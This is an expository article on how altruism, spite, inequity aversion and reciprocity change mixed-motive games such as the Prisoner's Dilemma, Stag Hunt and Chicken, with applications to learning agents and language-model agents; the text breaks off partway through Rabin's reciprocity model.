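# Other-regarding preferences of AI agents in mixed-motive games

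## What the numbers in a payoff matrix stand for

An agent has other-regarding preferences when it cares about how another party fares as well as about its own outcome, whether it wants that party to do well or badly. A parent who gives up a holiday to pay for a child's lessons has such preferences, and so does a litigant who spends more on lawyers than the claim is worth to hurt the other side. Economists and psychologists have long studied these preferences with small games played for money, and AI researchers now use the same games to study software agents that interact with people and each other. The effect of these preferences on a game depends on what the numbers in its payoff matrix measure, which writers often leave unspecified.

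### Best replies and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A game is a situation in which at least one agent can get what it wants only by anticipating what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill, which requires thinking only about mass, slope and force, with kicking a person down it, which requires anticipating the person's countermeasures.

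In the story behind the best-known game, the police have arrested two people for armed robbery but can prove only that they stole the getaway car. Each prisoner may confess or refuse, without knowing what the other does. If both refuse, each serves two years. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten.

A payoff matrix shows a two-player game as a grid. One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. The cell where the two meet holds a number for each player, with Row's first. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing to confess counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

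| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the move that gives a player its highest payoff against a particular move by the other. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is Row's best reply whatever Column does, so it is a dominant strategy for Row, and the same is true for Column. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. Mutual defection is the only one here, and it gives each player 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because a player who expects the other to keep the promise still gets more by defecting.

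In the general form, T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the payoff to the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the matrix above, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. R is also larger than the average of T and S (3 against 2.5), so two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than they would by always cooperating.

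According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950, they persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the prison story for an audience of psychologists.

### Stag Hunt and Chicken

Put the same four numbers in different cells and the problem changes. In the Stag Hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. (In this version a second hare hunter is unwelcome competition.)

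| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each hunter's best reply is to do what the other does. There are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both hunters prefer the first. Neither is tempted to cheat, but a hunter who lacks assurance that the partner will hunt stag may settle for hare. With these payoffs, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the partner does so is above one third.

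In Chicken two drivers race towards each other and each may swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium where the other swerves.

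All three games are what the economist Schelling (1980) called mixed-motive games in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He proposed plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's value on each axis. If all the points lie on a falling line, whatever helps one player hurts the other, and the game is pure conflict. If they all lie on a rising line, the players want the same thing and need only coordinate. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of outcomes that the players rank the same way and at least one pair that they rank in opposite ways. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) helps both players, while moving from (5, 0) to (0, 5) helps Column at Row's expense. Schelling illustrates this with Holmes and Moriarty on separate trains. Both win something if they get off at the same station, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another.

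Schelling's term "mixed-motive" refers to the "ambivalence" of a player's relation to the other player, who is both partner and rival. He said explicitly that he did not mean a player who is unclear about its own preferences, though some readers take "motive" that way. In all of these games, Row ranks the four outcomes in a definite order.

### Material payoffs and utilities

A 5 in a payoff matrix may be a material payoff, such as five dollars or five points, which is what the player receives before any concern for others is counted. Or it may be a utility, a number that represents how the player ranks outcomes once everything it cares about is counted. Here x denotes material payoff and U denotes utility. Both rank outcomes the same way for a player who cares only about its own material payoff, which is probably why so many expositions switch between them without harm. For a player with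 other-regarding preferences, x and U can rank outcomes differently.

In game theory proper, the numbers in a payoff matrix are utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory takes a utility function to cover "everything that player cares about", whatever that may be. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, describes the preferences behind the numbers as "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank outcomes against each other, and subjective because they are states of mind that explain choices only together with beliefs. A prisoner's ranking of outcomes by years served is only a partial evaluation. If the prisoner also cares what happens to the partner, the total evaluation includes that too, and the matrix represents the total evaluation. Only the order of the numbers matters. Hausman notes that replacing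 a player's top payoff with 12 or 12,468 and the bottom one with −36 would leave the game unchanged.

Ken Binmore and other game theorists also want the numbers to be total, but they define them by choice. They follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. "Agents maximise utility" is then true by definition, and the theory applies to bees, firms and countries as well as it does to people. Hausman objects that the Prisoner's Dilemma does not fit this account. In the matrix, Row prefers the outcomes in which Column cooperates, but Row never chooses Column's move, so no choice Row makes in the game could reveal that preference. A defender can answer that Row would choose (3, 3) over (1, 1) if somebody offered the pair directly. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about a choice Row has not made. Amartya Sen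 has separate objections to equating preference with choice. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), rejects Hausman's definition for a different reason. He thinks economics needs no explicit definition of preference, though he grants that Hausman has produced a useful model of the theory.

Hausman and Binmore disagree about whether U summarises a player's state of mind or a pattern of choice. On either view, U already includes anything that affects how the player ranks the outcomes, such as sympathy for other players.

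### Sympathetic prisoners, and sympathy counted twice

If each prisoner in the prison story minds a year of the partner's sentence half as much as a year of their own, each prefers outcomes with a lower total of their own years plus half the partner's.

Each prisoner here minds a year of the partner's sentence half as much as a year of their own. If both refuse, each serves 2 years and counts the partner's 2 as 1 more, for a total of 3. A prisoner who confesses while the partner refuses goes free but counts the partner's 10 years as 5. A prisoner who refuses while the partner confesses bears the full 10. If both confess, each bears 5 plus 2.5, or 7.5. Refusing (3) is now better than confessing (5) against a partner who refuses, while confessing (7.5) is still better than refusing (10) against a partner who confesses. The best reply is to match the partner, so the game is a Stag Hunt. The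 sentences have not changed, but the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma because T is no longer greater than R.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma specifies that both prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare, because the prison terms alone do not determine which game they are playing.

Unselfish players can also face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The entry on game theory describes two saints who want nothing for themselves, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other does, each saint does best for her children by naming her own city, so both do, and the agency makes the smallest donation.

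On the utility reading, telling the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma to care about each other does not solve it, because if they come to care enough, they are playing a different game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry bluntly rejects proposed solutions that quietly alter the payoffs, on the grounds that they address a different problem.

The opposite mistake is to add sympathy to numbers that already include it. Suppose the figures in the 5-3-1-0 game are material points, and each player values a point for the other half as much as a point for itself. The third column below adds half of Column's points to Row's. The last column shows the result of mistaking those totals for raw payoffs and adding half of Column's total again.

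| Outcome | Points (Row, Column) | Row's utility, sympathy counted once | Row's figure, sympathy counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Counting sympathy once turns the game into Chicken. Row still defects against a cooperator (5 against 4.5) but cooperates with a defector (2.5 against 1.5). Counting it twice makes cooperation dominant, since 6.75 beats 6.25 and 5 beats 2.25. A modeller who counted it twice by mistake would predict that both players cooperate, although under the correct payoffs one could exploit the other. The double-counted payoffs describe a player who values the other's points at four fifths of its own.

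One could reasonably object that sympathetic people may care about each other's satisfaction, which includes the other's sympathy, rather than each other's points. That model is coherent, but adding sympathy a second time does not compute it. One has to solve two equations together, in which each player's utility equals its own points plus half of the other's utility. The solution is four thirds of the figures in the single-count column, so the outcomes rank the same way and the game is still Chicken.

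Halving Column's payoff and adding it to Row's also requires a unit that both players share, such as years, dollars or points. Utilities that record only the order of a player's preferences have no such unit. Anyone may relabel Column's 5 as 12,468 without changing the game, and half of 12,468 would then outweigh everything else Row cares about. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use a player's choices among gambles to build utilities whose magnitudes matter, but their method sets each player's scale separately and provides no way to convert one player's utility into another's.

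Each reading is useful, but for studying other-regarding preferences it is best to treat 5, 3, 1 and 0 as material payoffs and to define U in terms of them. An experimenter controls the money and a designer controls the points, but neither controls how the players value them. With x held fixed, a researcher can ask how behaviour changes as concern for others grows, and whether that concern lowers the player's own material payoff.

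Only the utility reading makes the dominance argument conclusive. If Row ranks the outcomes 5, 3, 1, 0 with everything considered, knowingly cooperating contradicts that ranking. But this reading also means that no cooperating subject can refute the argument. A subject who cooperates in a laboratory game for money may care about the other person, in which case the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma, or may not have learned the game yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that people in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tend at first to cooperate, playing as if it were one round of many, and to defect after some experience. It concludes that the experimenter cannot claim to have set up the one-shot game until behaviour has settled down. Nash made a related point about Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds, arguing that a failure to defect throughout a repeated game does not show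 that defection would be irrational in a single game.

### Rewards, prompts and inferred preferences

The gap between x and U is more concrete in artificial agents, because somebody writes the numbers down, sometimes in several places. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) borrow two terms for it from social psychology. The "given matrix" holds the payoffs set by the rules of the game, and the "effective matrix" holds the outcomes as the player evaluates them, which are what the player acts on. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, doesn't distinguish between the two. The agent trains on the reward the environment gives, such as one point for each apple it picks. McKee and colleagues deliberately separated the two by subtracting a penalty from each agent's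 reward. The penalty grows as the division of rewards between the agent and the others departs from a target division. The environment still gives one point per apple, but the agent trains on its reward minus the penalty. According to the encyclopedia entry, human prisoners could escape their dilemma only by becoming different agents, and a designer can change learning agents in this way before the game begins.

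Language models add an objective written in words. Suppose a developer puts a model into the 5-3-1-0 game and instructs it to maximise its own points. "The agent's payoff" could then refer to four things, any two of which may differ. The first is the points the environment awards. The second is the reward from the model's earlier training, which may have rewarded it for being considerate to everyone in a conversation. The third is the selfish objective in the prompt. The fourth is the preference an observer infers from the model's behaviour, which may be a preference for joint gains if the model cooperates in most rounds. This inference is the least reliable of the four, since a purely selfish player would also cooperate if it expected retaliation in later rounds or misread the matrix.

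It may also be unclear whose interests the payoffs should represent. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expect machine agents to act often on behalf of particular humans. Two purchasing agents that want nothing for themselves can still end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each faithfully serves a different client. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue more generally that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

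## Altruism and spite as a weight on the other player's payoff

The simplest way to write concern for another player into a game is to add a share of that player's material payoff to one's own:

U = x_own + w · x_other

A player who puts weight w = 0 on the other's payoff is selfish, and one with w = 1 values a point for the other as much as a point for itself. A player with negative w is spiteful and loses utility when the other gains. Francis Edgeworth used such a weight in 1881 and called it a "coefficient of effective sympathy". *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) keeps his linear form and lets the weight range from −1 to 1.

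The formula assumes that w stays the same whether the other player is richer or poorer, friendly or hostile. This is a strong assumption, but it lets us calculate exactly how much altruism is needed to change a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Two thresholds

Suppose Column cooperates. Row's utility is R + wR if it cooperates too, and T + wS if it defects. Cooperating is a best reply when R + wR ≥ T + wS, which rearranges to

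w ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

Now suppose Column defects. Row's utility is S + wT if it cooperates and P + wP if it defects, so cooperating is a best reply when

w ≥ (P − S) / (T − P)

Each fraction is what Row loses by cooperating instead of defecting, divided by what Column gains. In the 5-3-1-0 game, if Column cooperates, Row's cooperation loses Row 2 points and gives Column 3 more, so Row needs a weight of at least 2/3 to cooperate. If Column defects, Row loses 1 point and Column gains 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. The table shows Row's utility at four weights.

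| Outcome | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Only Row defects | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Cooperation dominates |

When the weight is below 1/4, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 1/4 and 2/3 it becomes Chicken, and above 2/3 each player cooperates whatever the other does. Row needs less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator because the formula includes only points, and in this game a defector gains more points from Row's sacrifice.

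Two players with the same weight w in the Chicken range also have an equilibrium in which both randomise. Each cooperates with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w), which rises from 0 at w = 1/4 to 1 at w = 2/3.

Other Prisoner's Dilemmas pass through a Stag Hunt instead. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two reasons to defect: greed, the hope of exploiting a cooperator, and fear of being exploited by a defector. Players have both reasons in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only greed in Chicken and only fear in the Stag Hunt. In the thresholds, the numerator T − R measures greed and the numerator P − S measures fear. As w grows, the smaller of the two disappears first. In the 5-3-1-0 game, greed is worth 2 points and fear 1, so fear disappears first, leaving Chicken. In the prison story, greed is worth 2 years and fear 5, so greed disappears first, at w = 1/4, leaving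 a Stag Hunt until fear disappears at w = 1. Prisoners who count each other's years at half therefore play a Stag Hunt, with what Amartya Sen called assurance preferences, while the same weight in the points game leads to Chicken.

In a donation game the thresholds coincide. Each player may pay c so that the other receives b, where b is larger than c. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Cooperating costs c and gives the other b no matter what the other does, so both thresholds equal c/b. If 1 point paid brings the other 3, players with weights below 1/3 face a Prisoner's Dilemma and players with weights above 1/3 cooperate unconditionally, with nothing in between. (Biologists will recognise the form of Hamilton's rule, in which genetic relatedness takes the place of w.)

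A player's best replies depend only on its own weight, so two players with different weights may reply differently to the same move. Suppose Row has w = 0.5 and Column is selfish in the 5-3-1-0 game. Column defects whatever Row does, and Row's best reply is to cooperate, so Row scores 0 and Column scores 5. Two selfish players would have scored 1 each. Row's altruism raises the total payoff from 2 to 5, and Column gets all of it. Row still prefers this outcome to mutual defection because it gives Row a utility of 2.5 rather than 1.5.

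### Spite

Both thresholds are positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so a spiteful player always defects. The 5-3-1-0 game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma under mild spite. At w = −0.5, the four utilities are 5, 1.5, 0.5 and −2.5, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. At w = −1, each player cares only about the difference between the scores, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0 and the game is pure conflict.

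Spite matters more in games where selfish players could have done well. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a hunter with w below −0.4 prefers the hare even when certain that the partner will hunt stag, because it would rather give up 2 points than let the partner have 5. Spite turns the game between two such hunters into a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, a weight below −0.2 is enough to make a driver prefer crashing to swerving and letting the other win.

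Markets can fail in the same way. Lombardi and Tonin study a market where each side holds a different good and the ratio of the total offers sets the price. A larger offer by one seller helps the buyers and hurts the other sellers. In one example with two sellers and two buyers, each seller puts a weight of −1/2 on each buyer's payoff. The only equilibrium is that nobody trades, although trade would bring large gains.

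Altruism can also stop trade in this market if it is directed at traders on the same side. In another example, one seller puts a weight of 1/2 on a fellow seller's payoff and withdraws to spare that seller the competition. The remaining seller would receive everything the buyers offer for any quantity, however small, and so always wants to offer a little less, which means no equilibrium with trade exists. Lombardi and Tonin prove that an equilibrium with trade still exists when the altruism is towards the other side of the market. Their results depend on having few traders. Earlier work that they cite found that such weights make no difference in perfectly competitive markets, where no single trader can move the price.

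### Trying to see the weight in people's choices

Rossi, Tcheukam and Tembine (*Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma*, 2017) used the linear weight to explain why people cooperate in a game they play only once. They gave two questionnaires to 47 people aged 18 to 42. One was the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, whose 28 items cover perspective-taking, concern for others, identification with fictional characters, and distress at others' distress. The other described a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virtual partner and asked four yes-or-no questions, one about each combination of moves. The penalties, presumably in months of prison, were 6 each if both cooperated and 72 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator 120.

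Selfish players should all have defected, but 17 of the 47 cooperated throughout, 21 cooperated in some answers, and 9 never cooperated. Rossi and colleagues then added a weight on the partner's penalty. Greed is small in this game and fear is large, so the thresholds come in the opposite order to those of the 5-3-1-0 game. Cooperation is the best reply to cooperation at weights above 6/114, or about 0.05, but it is also the best reply to defection only at weights above 2/3. When both players' weights lie between these thresholds, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

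The model fits the answers, but it would have fitted almost any others too. Rossi and colleagues did not estimate anyone's weight, and a person with a weight of either 0.1 or 0.6 could reasonably cooperate or defect, depending on what they expect of their partner. At w = 1/4, cooperating is the better choice if the partner is more than 57 per cent likely to cooperate, and at w = 1/2 that threshold falls to 19 per cent.

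The evidence for a link to the empathy scores is also weak. Cooperation correlated at 0.63 with perspective taking among the 9 people who scored on that scale alone, and at 0.99 with the fiction scale, but the second figure comes from 3 people. When Rossi and colleagues checked 8 people who scored on none of the scales, they found a steeper relation between perspective taking and cooperation than among the 9, and accepted that perspective taking could not be the only cause. No money was at stake, and participants answered yes-or-no questions about outcomes, which is not quite the same as making moves in a game.

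### Social value orientation

In 1968 the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock avoided the problem of expectations by removing the second decision-maker. In their "decomposed games" one person chooses between allocations and the other receives a share, so the chooser needs no beliefs about what the other will do. Suppose the options are $100 for oneself and $10 for the other, or $85 for each. Someone who picks the equal split gives up $15 so that the other gets $75 more. On the linear formula, that person's w is at least 15/75, or 0.2.

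Social value orientation, or SVO, expresses the same trade-off as an angle. Put one's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. A player with angle θ maximises

U = x_own · cos θ + x_other · sin θ

Dividing by cos θ turns this into the earlier formula with w = tan θ. A third convention, common in engineering, splits a total weight of 1 between the players as (1 − α) · x_own + α · x_other, so w = α/(1 − α).

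| Weight w | SVO angle θ | Share α | In the 5-3-1-0 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −45° | none | Pure conflict |
| 0 | 0° | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1/4 | 14.0° | 0.2 | Border with Chicken |
| 2/3 | 33.7° | 0.4 | Border with dominant cooperation |
| 1 | 45° | 0.5 | Both maximise the total |
| No concern for self | 90° | 1 | Each maximises the other's score |

No finite weight w corresponds to 90°, so one advantage of the angle is that it covers this case. McKee and colleagues used such an angle to set the target division of rewards for their learning agents.

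Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published the slider measure of SVO in 2011, and researchers now use it widely. A person sees six items, each a row of nine allocations, and picks one from each. One row, for example, runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. The score is

SVO angle = arctan [ (mean given to other − 50) / (mean kept for self − 50) ]

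The formula subtracts 50 from each average because the ends of all six rows lie on a circle centred on 50 for each person. Someone whose choices average 80 for each person scores arctan(30/30), or 45°. Murphy and colleagues label scores above 57.15° altruistic, from 22.45° to 57.15° prosocial, from −12.04° to 22.45° individualistic, and anything lower competitive. Most adults score as prosocial or individualistic, and perhaps one in ten or fewer as competitive.

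The tangent of a slider score only approximates w. The allocations in each row lie on a straight line, so a player who followed the linear formula exactly would choose one end of it. Across the six rows, players with w = 0.1 and w = 0.3 would make identical choices and score 7.8°, while players with w = 0.6 and w = 0.8 would both score 37.1°. The score therefore cannot be used to tell whether such a player's w is above or below 1/4, or above or below 2/3. Someone who picks allocations from the middle of a row either chooses imprecisely or has preferences that no constant w describes. Nine further items help with one such case by separating people who want the largest total from people who want equal shares.

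### Caring about the other's utility

Row has so far cared about Column's points. Row might care instead about Column's utility, as in the earlier example where each player counted half of the other's. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* puts the problem as a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other and have pleasure meters on their abdomens. If a and b are the weights they put on each other's utility, then

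U1 = x1 + a · U2
U2 = x2 + b · U1

Substituting the lower equation into the upper one gives U1 = x1 + a·x2 + ab·U1, and so

U1 = (x1 + a · x2) / (1 − ab)
U2 = (x2 + b · x1) / (1 − ab)

If ab is below 1, the denominator is positive and the same for every outcome, so dividing by it doesn't change how either player ranks the outcomes. Two players who weight each other's utility by a and b therefore behave exactly like two players who weight each other's payoff by a and b, and both thresholds stay the same.

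The model breaks down when ab = 1. If both weights are 1, for example, the equations have no solution unless x1 and x2 add up to zero. When ab is greater than 1, the equations have a solution again, but it is absurd. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss an example from the economist David Pearce in which both weights are 2. The solution is U1 = −(x1 + 2·x2)/3, so two people who enjoy spaghetti and love each other would both be better off with less of it. Pearce explained the problem by tracing the effects of a loss. If Romeo loses one unit, his utility falls by 1, Juliet's then falls by 2, his falls by another 4, and the losses keep growing.

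With three players, the weight on another player's utility no longer equals the relative weight on that player's payoff. If each player puts a weight a on the utility of each of the others, the relative weight on each other player's payoff is a/(1 − a), so a = 0.25 becomes 1/3. The weight increases because I care about you both directly and through a friend who cares about you. Two players with a = 0.22 are in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they play 5-3-1-0 alone. If they have a mutual friend with the same weights who makes no move and wins no points, the relative weight rises to 0.28. This is above the threshold of 1/4, so their game becomes Chicken.

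The breaking point is also lower in a larger group. For n players with equal weights it is a = 1/(n − 1), so ten players must each keep a below 1/9. At a = 0.1, each already weights every other player's payoff half as much as their own. Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) treats the general case using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. For benevolent players with linear utilities, the condition is that some choice of units makes each player's weights on the others' utilities add up to less than 1. Designers who want many agents to value one another's satisfaction would have to stay within that limit or put the weights on payoffs instead, where no such limit applies.

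Ray and Vohra study games in which others affect a player only through their utilities. They prove that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal if each player's utility varies continuously with the others' and the equations linking players' utilities always have a single, stable solution, including when some players' utilities are held fixed. Pareto optimal means that no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The theorem covers spite as well as altruism. Roughly, a player at its best reply can't raise its own utility by a small change in its action, and it could help others only through that utility.

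This does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Column defects against a cooperating Row, Row's payoff drops from 3 to 0 because of Column's action, not Column's satisfaction. The game can be put into Ray and Vohra's form with a rule that ties a cooperator's payoff to the other player's utility, but they show that any such rule violates one of their conditions. They do not claim that their class of games is common, and they regard inefficient equilibria as the normal case when one player's actions affect another.

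### Altruists in each other's way

In *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020), a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle and must either brake or change lanes in front of a second car, which must either continue or give way. If the first car changes lanes and the second gives way, the first driver gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the first brakes and the second continues, the payoffs are reversed. The other two combinations, a collision and a stand-off, are bad for both drivers. Under the α convention, a driver whose α is above 1/2 prefers the outcome that gives the other driver 1. Two selfish drivers both press on and collide, while two full altruists both give way and neither gets anywhere.

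Geary and Gouk define the "area of conflict" as the share of driver pairs that clash in either way when each driver's α is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The area of conflict for this game is 0.5. It would be 1 if drivers always counted their own reward in full and w never exceeded 1, because then neither driver would ever prefer to yield.

The proposed remedy is for each driver to care about the other's altruistic reward, as Romeo and Juliet do. In this version, that changes the ranking because a driver's own reward already carries the factor 1 − α. The relative weight that driver 1 puts on driver 2's reward falls from α1/(1 − α1) to α1(1 − α2)/(1 − α1), so a driver defers less to another deferential driver. The area of conflict drops to 0.386. In lane-change simulations over 25 combinations of weights, the revised rule led to conflict in 9, the simple rule in 13, and planners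 without altruism in all 25.

That single figure combines stand-offs, where both cars give way, with collisions, where both press on. Under the simple rule, each happens in a quarter of pairs. Under the revised rule, Geary and Gouk's condition for conflict implies that stand-offs never happen in this game, but 38.6 per cent of pairs collide. Because collisions are more dangerous than stand-offs, it is doubtful that the revised rule is an improvement for cars.

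Players may also want exactly the same outcome and still miss it. Suppose two people each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matches are equilibria. Putting a weight w on the other player's payoff multiplies every number in the matrix by 1 + w, which leaves the problem unchanged. Row should choose A if it thinks Column is more than 1/3 likely to do so, whether Row is selfish or values Column's points as its own, and caring about Column gives Row no reason to expect Column to choose A.

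Almost everyone would still choose A. Colman (2007) argues in *Love is not enough* that other-regarding preferences cannot explain why players are drawn to the equilibrium that is better for all, which game theorists call payoff-dominant. He thinks an explanation must depart radically from standard theory by changing either the unit of agency, so that the players ask what "we" should do, or the account of rationality. Explaining the choice by custom or prior communication is consistent with his point, because it relies on where the players' expectations come from and not on their preferences. In other games, though, other-regarding preferences can eliminate the worse equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt above, a player who leaves the hares to the partner gives up 1 and raises the partner's payoff from 1 to 3. A weight over 1/2 on the partner's payoff therefore makes hunting stag dominant, and the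 worse equilibrium disappears.

More altruism can even lower everyone's payoff. Rossi and colleagues' game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. As w rises from 1/4 to 1/2, each player's probability of cooperating at this equilibrium falls from 4/7 to 4/21, and its expected penalty rises from about 45 to about 66. A player randomises only when indifferent between its moves, and a more altruistic player is indifferent only when facing a less cooperative partner. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) proves more generally that altruists can do worse than selfish or spiteful players in this way, but only at unstable equilibria. At stable ones, more altruism never lowers the social payoff. The randomising equilibrium here is unstable because if one player becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, the other's best reply is to cooperate for certain, so players who adjust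 to each other soon leave it.

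## Fairness, intentions and moral rules as preferences

A fixed weight makes a player equally generous to a rival who is ahead and a friend who is behind, but people in experiments don't behave that way. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Responders often reject low offers, which no player with a positive w would do. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes David Levine's 1998 comparison of such data with a model that gives each person one fixed weight. The rejections implied so much spite that proposers, who came from the same population, should have offered considerably more than they did.

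### Inequity aversion

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function in which the weight depends on who has more. For two players it is

U = x_own − α · max(x_other − x_own, 0) − β · max(x_own − x_other, 0)

Here α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much it dislikes being ahead. (This α is unrelated to the share α in the engineering convention.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α. A player with β = 1 would be indifferent between keeping a dollar of its lead and throwing it away.

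When the player is ahead, the formula reduces to (1 − β) · x_own + β · x_other, which is ordinary altruism. When the player is behind, it becomes (1 + α) · x_own − α · x_other, which is spite.

In the 5-3-1-0 game, suppose Column cooperates. Row gets 3 by cooperating. By defecting it gets 5 points and a lead of 5, worth 5 − 5β. Cooperating is a best reply when

β ≥ (T − R) / (T − S) = 2/5

A player with β = 2/5 who is ahead values the other's points at 2/3 of its own, so this threshold is equivalent to the altruist's threshold of 2/3. But if Column defects, Row gets −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defecting is the better reply for every permitted α. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium however much the players care about fairness. When β is above 2/5, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and the dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. An intermediate altruism weight instead turns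 the same game into Chicken.

| Outcome | Points (Row, Column) | Row's utility, altruism w = 0.5 | Row's utility, α = β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Resulting game | | Chicken | Stag Hunt |

The two models differ most when the player cooperates and Column defects. Column's 5 points raise an altruist's utility but lower that of an inequity-averse player, who cooperates only if it thinks the chance that Column will cooperate is at least (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1). A stronger dislike of unfairness to oneself (a higher α) makes cooperation harder to start. With α = β = 0.6 the required chance is 80 per cent, and if α rises to 2 it is about 92 per cent.

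Inequity aversion also does not easily explain why some people accept more inequality to raise the total payoff. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) used a more general function that puts weight ρ on the other's payoff when one is ahead and σ when one is behind, with the remaining weight on one's own payoff. Fehr and Schmidt's model is the case ρ = β and σ = −α. If both weights can be positive, Row cooperates with a cooperator when ρ is at least 2/5 and with a defector when σ is at least 1/5, so the 5-3-1-0 game can become a Stag Hunt, Chicken or a game in which cooperation dominates. According to Capraro and colleagues, positive weights accounted for 97 per cent of the choices in Charness and Rabin's dictator games, in which one person simply divides money, compared with 75 per cent for inequity aversion and 68 per cent for self-interest. Dictator games favour models that leave out resentment,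 because the recipient has done nothing for the dictator to resent.

### Intentions and character

Suppose a proposer with $10 can either split it evenly or keep $8 and offer $2, and chooses to keep $8. An inequity-averse responder values accepting at 2 − 6α and rejects if α is above 1/3. Now suppose a die picks the same split instead. The payoffs are the same, so the responder rejects again, and the proposer loses $8 over a split they did not choose. That seems wrong as a description of resentment, and two older ideas about reciprocity avoid this problem.

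Rabin's model of 1993 adds kindness to the material payoff:

U = x_own + k_other · (1 + k_own)

Here k_other is how kind the player believes the other is being, and k_own is how kind the player itself is being. An action's kindness is the payoff it gives the other player minus a fair reference payoff, divided by the full range of payoffs the actor could have given. The reference is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs the actor could have given through a Pareto-optimal outcome. In the 5-3-1-0 game, Row can give a cooperating Column 3 or 0, so the reference is 1.5 and cooperating has a kindness of 1.5/3, or 1/2. Defecting has a kindness of −1/2. The values are the same when Column defects.

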